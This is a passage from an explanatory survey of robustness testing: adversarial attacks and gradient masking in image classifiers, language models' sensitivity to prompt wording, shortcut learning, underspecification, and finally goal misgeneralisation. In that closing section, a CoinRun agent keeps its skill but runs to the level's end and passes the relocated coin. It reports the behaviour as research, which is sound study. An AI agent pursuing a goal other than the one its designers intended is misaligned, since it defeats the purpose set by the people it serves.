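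The other weakness is the cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the correct label a probability very close to 1, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all the class scores by 1,000 has this effect without changing a single answer. Croce and Hein therefore use a ratio that such rescaling leaves alone,

−(score of the correct class − best other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

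or, within AutoAttack, a variant that steers towards a chosen wrong label. AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image and counts the image as robust only if all four fail. The last column of the table shows how far each attack's estimate lay above that of the best single attack, on the network where it did worst.

| Attack | How it searches | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | PGD with automatic step size, raising the cross-entropy loss | 89 points |
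| APGD-DLR, targeted | The same steps with the ratio loss, trying nine wrong labels | under 12 points |
| FAB, targeted | Looks for the smallest perturbation that produces each of nine wrong labels | 59 points |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes and keeps those that help, using only the scores | 70 points |

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. For all but one, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. One MNIST network's robust accuracy fell from 64.25% to zero. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack, as still the most widely used benchmark of its kind.

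AutoAttack gives an upper bound on accuracy under attack, because its four finite searches can all fail on the same image even when a change that fools the network exists. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof. The two bounds are rarely as close as they were for one MNIST network in the study, where AutoAttack left accuracy at 93.96% and a proof guaranteed 93.32%.

### Defences that hide their gradients

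A defence can defeat a gradient attack by making the gradient useless, without removing any adversarial examples. Researchers call this gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence's design can cause it and how to get around each.

Some defences include a step with no useful gradient, such as compressing the image before classifying it. The attacker runs this step normally but replaces it with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. If the step barely alters the image, the attacker can often calculate the gradient as if the step did nothing. Other defences transform the input at random, so each gradient reflects only one draw, and the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. A third group passes the input through a long loop of calculations, which makes the gradient too small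 or too large to use. The attacker then rewrites the problem in variables that bypass the loop.

Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the methods broke six of these completely and one partly, leaving four with 0% accuracy. The network of Mądry and colleagues, which had been trained on perturbed images, kept 47% accuracy.

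After this, nearly all new papers included attacks adapted to their own defence, but this did not help much. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen such defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, using only known techniques. One of them, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can change which outputs are kept, so here the mapping is discontinuous by design. The original paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. In Croce and Hein's tests, the two PGD variants reduced this to 40.0% and 32.3%, and Square Attack, which does not use gradients, reduced it to 20.4%. By 2025, later analysis had overturned more than thirty peer-reviewed defences, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues,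 2025).

AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness, as it did for the defence "ensemble everything everywhere". This defence adds noise to copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. Under AutoAttack, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 61.8%. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, plotted the loss around an image and found so many spikes that any gradient search would get stuck. Ordinary PGD with 500 steps reduced the accuracy to 54.0%. Computing the perturbations on a copy that averaged the predictions, then applying them to the real defence, reduced it to 32.6%. Averaging over the random noise reduced it to 27.5%, and more steps with a different loss reduced it to 11.3%. They used only 100 test images, but a fall of 50 points is far outside the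 margin of error.

Attackers also make mistakes. An earlier version of the same evaluation allowed perturbations up to ten times too large, because each stage of the attack measured its limit from the previous stage's output. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's inventors, found the bug. An attack that leaves the allowed set doesn't give a valid upper bound, so the corrected evaluation saves the altered images, and a separate program compares them with the originals and runs the defence on them.

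Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack has failed because of hidden gradients. Each is a result that a working attack should not produce.

| Warning sign | Why it points to a failed attack |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats a many-step attack | The many-step search has more chances to correct its direction |
| An attack without the weights beats one with them | The second attacker has all the first one's information and more |
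| Some images survive perturbations of unlimited size | An unlimited attacker could swap in a picture of something else |
| Random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack missed | A directed search of the same set should do at least as well |
| A larger limit does not produce more errors | The larger set contains the smaller one |

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues suggest further checks on an attack. Doubling its number of steps should not change the result, and attacks transferred from a similar network should do worse than direct ones. These comparisons should be made image by image, since averages can hide cases where the weaker attack did better.

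A defence can pass the tests and still have hidden gradients, because the five signs miss some cases, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. Gradient masking does not require an exotic design either. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports a fully differentiable network that kept 90.8% accuracy under a gradient attack when its true robust accuracy was below 20%. *RobustBench* (2020) excludes some of the hardest designs to test, including those whose gradients are mostly zero. Croce and Hein themselves say that AutoAttack is a minimum test for unusual defences. For these, the most trustworthy figure comes from people who studied the particular defence and tried hard to break it.

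### When random perturbations are the better test

Often nobody is attacking. A camera produces noise and a file loses detail in compression, but neither searches for the worst case. For such uses, the share of random perturbations that cause an error may matter more than whether a bad one exists. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compare training methods by the complementary quantity, called probabilistic robustness:

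PR(x) = P[h(x + δ) = y], with δ drawn from a chosen distribution of noise

They average this over the test images that the network classifies correctly without noise. The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with each pixel value changed by a random amount up to the stated limit.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | PR, noise up to 0.03 | PR, noise up to 0.12 |
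|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| Images with random noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| Images perturbed by PGD | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |

The ordinary network copes well with light noise but is useless against an attacker. *PRBench* says that training on perturbed images improves probabilistic robustness "for free", but the scores exclude images that the network gets wrong even without noise. Multiplying each score by the network's clean accuracy gives a rough estimate of the share of all noisy images it gets right. With light noise, this is about 93% for the ordinary network and 84% for the one trained on PGD perturbations, so the ordinary network is the better choice if only light noise is expected. With heavy noise, the estimates are about 45% and 80%, so the PGD-trained network is better.

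Probabilistic robustness is therefore the better measure when the tester knows how the source of the perturbations behaves and the user can tolerate a small failure rate. It also depends on simulating the right noise, since a score for random pixel changes is little help in predicting how a network will handle rain on the lens. Very low failure rates take many trials to confirm. To show with 95% confidence that an image's failure rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million random perturbations without an error.

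If someone gains from an error, the worst case matters again, even if that person knows nothing about gradients. If 1% of random alterations to a picture fool the network, an attacker who submits a thousand randomly altered copies is almost certain to get at least one past it.

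## Measuring and reducing a language model's sensitivity to wording

A tester can measure the distance between two images by subtracting their pixel values, and can therefore limit worst-case perturbations to a size such as 8/255. Sentences have no such natural distance. Adding "not" to an instruction changes one word and reverses the meaning, while a good paraphrase may change every word and keep it. A limit on the number of altered letters could therefore allow the reversed instruction but exclude the paraphrase. The tester instead has to choose kinds of change that should keep the meaning, check that they do, and then measure how often the model's answers go from right to wrong.

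Older language models were extremely sensitive to the form of the prompt, the text a user gives them. In 2024 Sclar and colleagues found accuracy gaps of up to 76 points between prompts that differed only in details such as separators, capital letters and spacing, as described in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026). Making models larger did not help much at the time. Cao and colleagues found a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, and its scores varied slightly more from prompt to prompt than those of the 7-billion-weight version.

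### Choosing changes and checking the meaning

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, set out a general procedure and applied it to newer models. The group, mostly at Meta, took standard benchmarks and altered the questions in four ways:

- Word-level changes add typos or extra spaces, split or join words, or delete common words.
- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the text.
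- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory restatement.
- Paraphrasing replaces the question with a version reworded by another model, GPT-4o.

A change counts as keeping the meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to reach it. The researchers checked the four riskiest changes: typos, deleted words, joined words and split words. They used GPT-5 to assess 2,400 altered questions, and it found five that had lost something essential, for instance because the change had broken up "greater than". Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and their labels matched GPT-5's 94% of the time. People also rated the paraphrases, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5.

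Five failures in 2,400 cannot explain a loss of several points, so the altered questions were answerable. They may still have been harder, because the default typo setting alters each word with a probability of one half, and people might also make more mistakes on such text.

### Separating hard questions from sensitivity to wording

A model can get a question wrong because the question is hard or because the wording threw it off. To separate the two, Romanou and colleagues put every question to the model in every wording and record Y = 1 for a right answer and Y = 0 for a wrong one. They then split the variance of Y:

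Var(Y) = Var over questions of (share of wordings answered correctly) + average over questions of (variance across wordings)

The first term is large when the model always gets some questions right and always gets others wrong. The second is large when its answer to the same question switches between right and wrong as the wording changes. Brittleness is the second term divided by the total.

Take four questions in four wordings:

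| Question | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C | Wording D | Share right | Variance across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | right | right | wrong | wrong | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | right | right | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Half of the sixteen answers are right, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The shares 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.5 have a variance of 0.125, which is the part due to difficulty. The last column averages 0.125, which is the part due to wording. Brittleness is the wording part divided by the total, 0.125/0.25 = 0.5.

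All four wordings in the table score 50%, so a tester who compared only these totals would find no sensitivity. Sadrieh measured how much sensitivity is lost in such totals, using four small models and eleven sets of questions. For each question, he took the gap between its best and worst wording. He then averaged these gaps and compared the result with the gap between the best and worst totals. On average, 54% of the sensitivity was lost in the totals, because a wording that helped with one question hurt with another.

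Brittleness is a share of the variance and doesn't measure its size, so it needs to be read beside accuracy. A model that gets each question right in 99 wordings out of 100 has a brittleness of 100%, because none of its errors come from consistently hard questions, while a model that always gets the same half of the questions wrong has a brittleness of zero. Brittleness also rises if the tester picks harsher changes. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so their score counts any chance variation between runs as sensitivity to wording.

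### Results for recent models

The table shows average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks without worked examples in the prompt, and the points lost to the most harmful change of each kind.

| Model | Accuracy, original questions | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
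| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level changes hurt every model by a similar amount, whatever its size. Of these changes, random runs of extra spaces hurt Opus 4.5 the most. The effect of padding varied much more between models. Adding five quotation marks at each end halved Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy but lowered GPT-5's by less than a point. Paraphrases did little harm to models other than GPT-5, perhaps because a model's rewording tends to be plainer than the original. GPT-5 used minimal reasoning, as it does in many automated tests, so its results here are not the best it can achieve.

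Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) and for more than a quarter in Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. A single kind of change also altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, so a lead of a point or two on a benchmark may depend on how the questions are formatted.

The results for programming need more cautious interpretation. On HumanEval, where a model completes short Python functions, word-level changes cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model had copied the damaged words into its code, including a variable name with a space in the middle, so the code would not run, although the intended logic was often intact. Exact spelling is part of a program's meaning, so these changes are a poor example of ones that should make no difference.

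### Instructions that people read the same way

Newer models are still sensitive to the phrasing of a simple instruction. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, tested thirteen models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with its reasoning switched off. Each of 100 short tasks asked for an answer of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and only the phrasing of that rule varied. These are averages for eleven of the models:

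| Instruction | Answers of the right length |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9% |
| Use no word count except N | 18.7% |

The last figure comes from a second run, in which the score with the plain instruction was 49.2%. Opus 4.8 ranked first with the plain instruction and fifth with the last one.

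Negative phrasing explains only part of the effect. In a comparison of nine models, a positive sentence that put the number at the end scored 36.7%, against 54.9% for the plain instruction. When the rule was to return data in a strict format, the "avoid" version did best. Ambiguity does not fully explain the effect either. All five people who judged the instruction "Your answer should have no length other than N words" understood it as requiring exactly N words, yet the models followed it 12.2 percentage points less often than the plain one. A company that writes rules for its model's behaviour therefore cannot assume that two phrasings of a rule will have the same effect.

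Strict scoring makes these gaps look larger, since an answer of nine words fails as completely as one of ninety. When any length from 8 to 12 words was acceptable, six of the models complied 89.4% of the time with the plain instruction and 80.6% with the "avoid" version. Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, where they added one irrelevant polite, random or abusive word to the end of a question. When the models had to answer in a single token (a word or word fragment), a random word such as "banana" lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 59.1% to 45.9%. When the models could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not statistically significant. A tester should therefore let the model answer as it would in use, and check whether the answers marked as errors are really wrong.

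None of these studies tested GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.2. They also mostly limited the models' reasoning, so their figures may overstate how sensitive the best current models are in normal use.

### Why prompts with one meaning get different answers

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, explain the effect with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function near a point by a straight line. A language model turns a prompt into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and recalculates it at every layer. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states of two equivalent prompts at some layer, and let π(y | h) be the probability that the model then gives to the correct next token y. For small differences,

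log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ ∇ log π(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)

The gradient ∇ here is with respect to the hidden state, not the weights or the pixels. A product of two lists of numbers is never larger than the product of their lengths, so

|change in log probability| ≤ ‖∇ log π(y | h₀)‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖

up to the error of the approximation. If the gradient had length 0.01 and the hidden states were 70 apart, for example, the limit would be 0.7, and rewording could at most double or halve the probability of the correct token. The model is guaranteed to treat the prompts alike only if the product is close to zero.

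Liu and Chu calculated both factors for small models of up to 4 billion weights, using 12 prompt templates. In Llama 3.2-3B, the distance between the hidden states of equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank over the same layers, but the product of the two still rose. They contrast this with a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, which mostly drew images of the same class closer together before the final stage. They argue that a language model scatters prompts it should group, and so has to learn each phrasing separately. Sensitivity fell when they forced the hidden states of two equivalent prompts to be equal at one layer.

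The formula is a useful way to think about the problem, but the evidence for scattering is weaker than it looks. Liu and Chu scaled the ResNet vectors to length one before measuring the distances between them, so those distances can never exceed 2. A distance of 70 must come from unscaled vectors, so some of the growth may only mean that hidden states get longer in later layers. A straight-line approximation is also least reliable over large distances. Making two hidden states equal would reduce sensitivity under almost any explanation, because the model then has less information to distinguish the prompts. Finally, the limit is only the most the answer could move, and the actual change can be much smaller. If the difference between the hidden states is at right angles to the gradient, the probability hardly changes, however far apart they are.

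### Reasoning and voting

The simplest remedy is to have the model reason before it answers. Romanou and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4.5 with three of the most damaging word-level changes. The changes reduced accuracy from 92.00% to 89.21% without step-by-step reasoning and from 93.02% to 90.64% with it, so reasoning shrank the loss from 2.79 points to 2.38, or by about 15%. These scores are not comparable with those in the earlier table, because this comparison pooled all the questions and left out those where the software could not find an answer. Reasoning is worth having for the extra accuracy, but it leaves most of the sensitivity in place and makes every answer longer and more expensive. The changes also damaged the reasoning itself, which a GPT-5 judge rated about two points lower out of 100.

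Another option is to ask the same question in several wordings and take the most common answer. If there are only two possible answers and the model picks the right one in 70% of wordings, a vote over five randomly chosen wordings is right 84% of the time. If the model is right in 30% of wordings, the vote is right 16% of the time, and at 50% voting changes nothing. So voting makes answers steadier, but it raises accuracy only if the model already answers most questions correctly in most wordings.

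Asking each question in five wordings also takes five times the computation, and a person or model has to write the wordings. Votes are hard to count when the answers are essays rather than multiple-choice selections. As Sadrieh points out, methods like this leave the model unchanged, so the sensitivity returns when the user stops applying them. Searching for one good prompt takes less computation per question, but the search has to be repeated for each task, and no single prompt can be best for every question when the best wording varies.

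### Training for the same answer

Training could remove the sensitivity once instead of correcting for it at every use. A method called PPCL does this by penalising disagreement between wordings:

loss = usual loss + λ · JS(p₁, p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the model's average token probabilities for the answer under two wordings. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when they are identical and grows as they become more different. λ sets the weight of this penalty. The usual loss is still needed because a model that gave the same wrong answer to every wording would incur no penalty. A related method, CoIN, trains the model to make the hidden states of equivalent prompts more similar and those of different questions less similar.

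Sadrieh compared these methods with training on many wordings. He trained two Llama and two Qwen models, with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights, on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with kinds of task absent from training. PPCL did best on Llama 3.1-8B but worse than single-wording training on both Qwen models. On the Llama models, it made the probabilities agree closely for familiar tasks, but this advantage disappeared on the new ones. CoIN was steadier but rarely beat plain training on varied wordings.

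Varied wordings alone brought larger gains, at least for small models. In the follow-up paper, *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) scored answers from 0 to 1 by word overlap with the correct answer. Training on many templates, with only one template in each batch, raised Llama 3.2-1B's score on its worst wording from 0.210 to 0.363. Sadrieh's thesis favours shuffling all the templates together, which gave the best average score on three of the four models, but the follow-up found one template per batch more reliable for the worst wording. Both advise against putting every wording of the same example into one batch.

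The thesis traces the problem with such batches to conflicting gradients. In Llama 3.2-1B, at least two wordings pushed the same weight in opposite directions for 57% of the weights, and averaging the gradients cancelled about a fifth of their size. Sadrieh's own method, Prompt-TIES, handles the conflict in three steps:

1. Calculate a separate gradient for each wording and set the smallest 20% of its entries to zero.
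2. For each weight, add up the gradients and note whether the total is positive or negative.
3. Average only the gradients that have the same sign as the total.

On the two small models, this method and a close variant roughly halved the variance across wordings, measured on questions that the model could answer in at least one wording. Among six COPA questions on which ordinary training gave very unsteady answers, Prompt-TIES made Llama 3.2-1B answer four the same way every time, but one of those answers was always wrong. The method also has to hold one gradient per wording in memory. It had no advantage on the two 8-billion-weight models, possibly because Sadrieh trained these with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

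None of the training methods came close to removing sensitivity to wording. The gap between the best and worst wording still equalled 34% of the average score on Llama 3.1-8B and 57% on Llama 3.2-1B. Both studies started from models that had not yet learned to follow instructions and tested them mostly on short answers, so it is unknown how much the same training would help a large commercial model.

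## Finding out whether the network relies on the wrong cues

When a network does well on its test set but badly in a new hospital or country, the main reason is usually that it has learned a shortcut, a cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but not in general. Training data rarely rule out shortcuts, and networks tend to learn whichever cue is easiest. The ordinary test score doesn't reveal a shortcut, because one that works on the training set also works on a test set from the same source. Testers have to change the cues on purpose to find it.

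### Cows on grass, camels on sand

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 500 photographs of cows and 500 of camels. Of the cows, 475 stand on grass and 25 on sand, and for the camels the numbers are reversed. The table compares the rule "grass means cow, sand means camel", which ignores the animal, with an ideal rule that uses only the animal's shape.

| Test images | Animals on their usual background | Background rule | Shape rule |
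|---|---|---|---|
| Same proportions as in training | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Balanced | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Reversed | 5% | 5% | 100% |

Adding a million photographs in the same proportions would leave every figure in the table unchanged. They would include more exceptions, such as cows on beaches, which might help a network learn shape but would not force it to.

Training may not find the shape rule, even though it also does better on the training pictures, because a network can reach 100% on those pictures by using the background for the 950 typical ones and memorising the 50 exceptions. Zhang and colleagues showed that networks can memorise 50,000 random labels, so memorising 50 will be easy. Such a network would still score about 95% on new pictures of the same kind, and a developer who saw 100% in training and 95% in testing would probably be satisfied.

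### Many rules fit the same data

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many such failures and demonstrates the problem with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small fully connected network learned to tell them apart and did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the objects to other positions, it did no better than guessing.

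At least three rules fit the training pictures: classifying by the object's shape, by its position, or by the number of white pixels, which differed because the moons were smaller. The pictures don't show which rule the researchers intended. A tester can make the position rule fail by moving the objects and the pixel rule fail by resizing them, but has to think of making those changes.

The design of the network also affects which rule it learns. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have used the position shortcut, because it shares weights across positions. They call all the assumptions that a model brings to the data its inductive bias, and argue that data alone rarely determine which rule the model learns. Even very large datasets contain shortcuts, because many shortcuts reflect real regularities, such as the fact that cows mostly stand on grass.

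In one medical example, a network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token that appeared on one hospital's scans. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the hospital alone was a fair predictor of the diagnosis.

### Why training favours the easy cue

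Gradient descent strengthens a cue only while there is still error for that cue to remove. Take a simple classifier that adds up two cues, the background and the animal's shape, and suppose that shape always points to the right animal. With cross-entropy loss, the push on the shape weight is the average of 1 − p, where p is the probability given to the correct label. At the start p is 0.5 for every picture, so the push is 0.5. If the background is much easier to extract, the classifier learns it first and soon gives 95% probability to whichever animal usually goes with it. The push is then

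0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095

where the first product comes from the typical pictures and the second from the exceptions. It has fallen to less than a fifth of its starting value before the classifier has learned anything about shape. In this two-cue model some push always remains, so shape would win eventually. A deep network can remove most of the remaining error by memorising the exceptions, after which there is little left to drive it towards shape.

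*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tests how strong this preference is. It measures how simple a cue is by counting the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that cue alone. The boundary needs one piece if one class always has positive values and the other negative, and four if the classes alternate in five bands along the number line.

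Each artificial example consisted of 50 numbers. One was a simple cue, the other 49 were five-band cues, and any one of the 50 was enough to classify every example correctly. The trained networks used only the simple cue. In another version, the simple cue carried no information for a tenth of the examples, so a network using only that cue could classify at most 95% correctly, while a five-band cue would still have allowed 100%. The networks still relied on the simple cue. The preference for simple cues can therefore reduce accuracy even on familiar data.

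Shah and colleagues used artificial datasets and only conjecture that the result holds more widely. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) later defined the bias rigorously, roughly as the output depending on only a few combinations of the inputs, and showed that networks with one hidden layer have it. It is less certain how extreme the bias is in large networks trained on real photographs. Still, the preference for simple mappings, which Wilson credits for good results on familiar data, seems to be a cause of failure on unfamiliar data.

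Removing the obvious shortcuts may not be enough. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a model's preference for simplicity can hurt some groups even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because one group's examples are more complex for the model than another's.

### Swapping one cue and keeping the rest

The most direct test breaks the link between one cue and the label:

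1. Choose a suspect cue, such as the background, and find a way to replace it without altering anything else.
2. Give each test image a replacement taken at random from another test image, whatever that image's label.
3. Measure accuracy against the original labels.
4. Repeat the test the other way round, keeping the suspect cue and replacing everything else.

If accuracy falls to chance in step 3 and stays the same in step 4, the network relies entirely on the suspect cue. In the cow and camel example, random backgrounds would reduce the accuracy of the background rule from 95% to 50% and leave the accuracy of the shape rule unchanged. An accuracy of 80% would suggest that the network uses both rules.

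Shah and colleagues ran this test on images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a CIFAR-10 vehicle in the bottom half. One class had a zero above a car, and the other had a one above a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, swapping the digits reduced the networks' score to 0.5, while swapping the vehicles left it at 1. Swapping the vehicles also barely changed the networks' outputs for individual images, so the networks were about as confident when the vehicle contradicted the digit. Neither combining the predictions of several networks nor training on perturbed images fixed the problem on these datasets.

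Editing real photographs can itself lower accuracy, because a cow pasted onto a beach has odd edges and the wrong lighting. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues allowed for this in *Noise or Signal* (2020) by comparing objects pasted onto random backgrounds with objects pasted onto backgrounds from pictures of the same class of object, so that both sets had the flaws that pasting causes. The test also works only if the tester suspects the right cue, which is hard when a network uses predictive patterns that people cannot see.

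### Shape against texture

Some cues are hard to swap because every object has them. A cat always has both a shape and a surface. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) got around this by making the two disagree. The researchers used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to produce images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They then recorded whether people and networks answered "cat" or "elephant", and calculated

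shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* describes how people went by shape almost every time, while four networks leaned towards texture. The shape bias was about 96% for people and 22% for a ResNet-50. Training a ResNet-50 on repainted ImageNet pictures, in which texture no longer predicted the label, raised its shape bias to 81%. The network's design was the same, so the lean towards texture came largely from the data. Larger models have also moved towards shape. Dehghani and colleagues' *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reported a shape bias of 87% for a network with 22 billion weights.

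The formula excludes every image that the network classified as neither the shape nor the texture, so a network that usually gives neither answer can still get a high score. Because the score measures which cue the network follows when the two conflict, it also gives little information about how well the network recognises shape alone. Testing that requires images in which shape is the only cue.

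In September 2026 Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published such a comparison in the journal *iScience*, testing people and more than 200 networks with many different designs and training methods. They altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories, according to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026). Some versions were solid black silhouettes, and others showed only a texture, such as fur, with no outline. A third kind filled the picture with many small objects, which kept the inner details but destroyed the usual outline. The networks consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette was available, and no network matched the human pattern of results across all the conditions.

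The comparison shows that a weakness is common among networks as people now build and train them. It cannot establish that the gap is structural rather than a problem of data or scale, as Voss (2026) presents it in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, because a different kind of training might still remove it. The repainted pictures greatly changed the behaviour of a ResNet-50. Doshi (2025) likewise found that standard convolutional networks do not join aligned edges into long contours as people do, but that further training can teach them to. Voss also warns of trouble with partly hidden pedestrians and cars in fog. This is plausible, but fog and silhouettes remove different information, so a developer of driving software would have to test on foggy pictures.

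Networks can still use shape, even though they do so less well than people. The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) reports that AI systems easily recognised an outline of a banana and a silhouette of a bear in tests like those a neurologist might give a stroke patient. Silhouettes are a narrow test of shape, since a real object's shape also appears in its shading and inner edges. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Baker, Cutler and colleagues (2026) found that people classified objects by shape better than every network did, but that the gap narrowed when these three-dimensional cues were present. The published version of the study used 120,000 images of objects with substituted textures, seen from many viewpoints.

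Networks may rely mostly on local parts of an outline. When experimenters keep small stretches of an outline but break up the overall shape, human accuracy falls to 28%, while convolutional networks still give the same labels. A high shape bias could therefore come from recognising parts such as an ear or a paw, so tests of whole-shape recognition should include jumbled outlines as a control.

### Retraining with other random seeds

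Training the same network several times can reveal a problem even when the developer has no particular cue in mind. The copies use the same data and settings and differ only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. If they score the same on the ordinary test set but differ on other data, the training procedure does not determine which mapping the network learns. D'Amour and colleagues named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020).

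One of their illustrations is a forecast made in the first weeks of an epidemic. Let β be the rate at which an infectious person infects others, per day, and D the number of days for which people stay infectious. While nearly everyone can still catch the disease, cases grow in proportion to

e^((β − 1/D)t)

so the early figures determine only β − 1/D. With β = 0.2 and D = 10, the growth rate is 0.1 per day. With β = 0.6 and D = 2, it is also 0.1. The standard equations predict that about 80% of people will eventually catch the disease in the first case and about 31% in the second. A forecaster with perfect early data could not choose between them without knowing something else, such as how long patients stay infectious.

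The key experiment with deep networks used 50 copies of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Their accuracy on the ordinary test averaged about 76%, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average was about 20% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. A developer who picked a copy by its ordinary test score would in effect have been choosing its resistance to pixelation at random. The researchers found similar variation in medical networks, including some for detecting eye disease that were tested on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

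Agreement between copies is weaker evidence than disagreement. On ObjectNet, the household photographs with unusual angles and backgrounds, the 50 copies averaged about 26% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so they had all lost most of their accuracy, and by almost the same amount. When every copy learns the same shortcut, as in the experiments of Shah and colleagues, comparing retrained copies doesn't reveal it, and a test that changes the cue is needed.

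To use the method, a developer would:

1. Train perhaps ten copies with different seeds, and confirm that they do equally well on the ordinary test set.
2. Score each copy on several stress tests, which are test sets that each change one condition expected in use, such as the camera or the lighting.
3. Compare the spread on each stress test with the spread on the ordinary test.
4. If one copy does clearly better, check it on new stress data before choosing it, since the best of ten scores is partly luck.

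Training ten copies takes ten times as much compute as training one, which is impractical for the largest models. Changing the seed only in the last stage of training takes less compute, but it cannot detect variation that arises earlier. D'Amour and colleagues used this method with a larger image network.

### Agents that keep their skill and pursue another goal

In reinforcement learning, a network controls an agent that acts in an environment, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. An agent that learns a shortcut can remain skilled in a new situation but pursue a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training. This is called goal misgeneralisation. "Goal" here means the outcome that the agent's behaviour consistently brings about, whether or not the agent has desires.

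*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, gives the standard demonstration. It uses CoinRun, a platform game in which a character runs past pits and enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agent still jumped over the obstacles skilfully and ran to the right-hand end, often passing the coin. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in training, much as the animal and the background predicted the same label for most of the cows.

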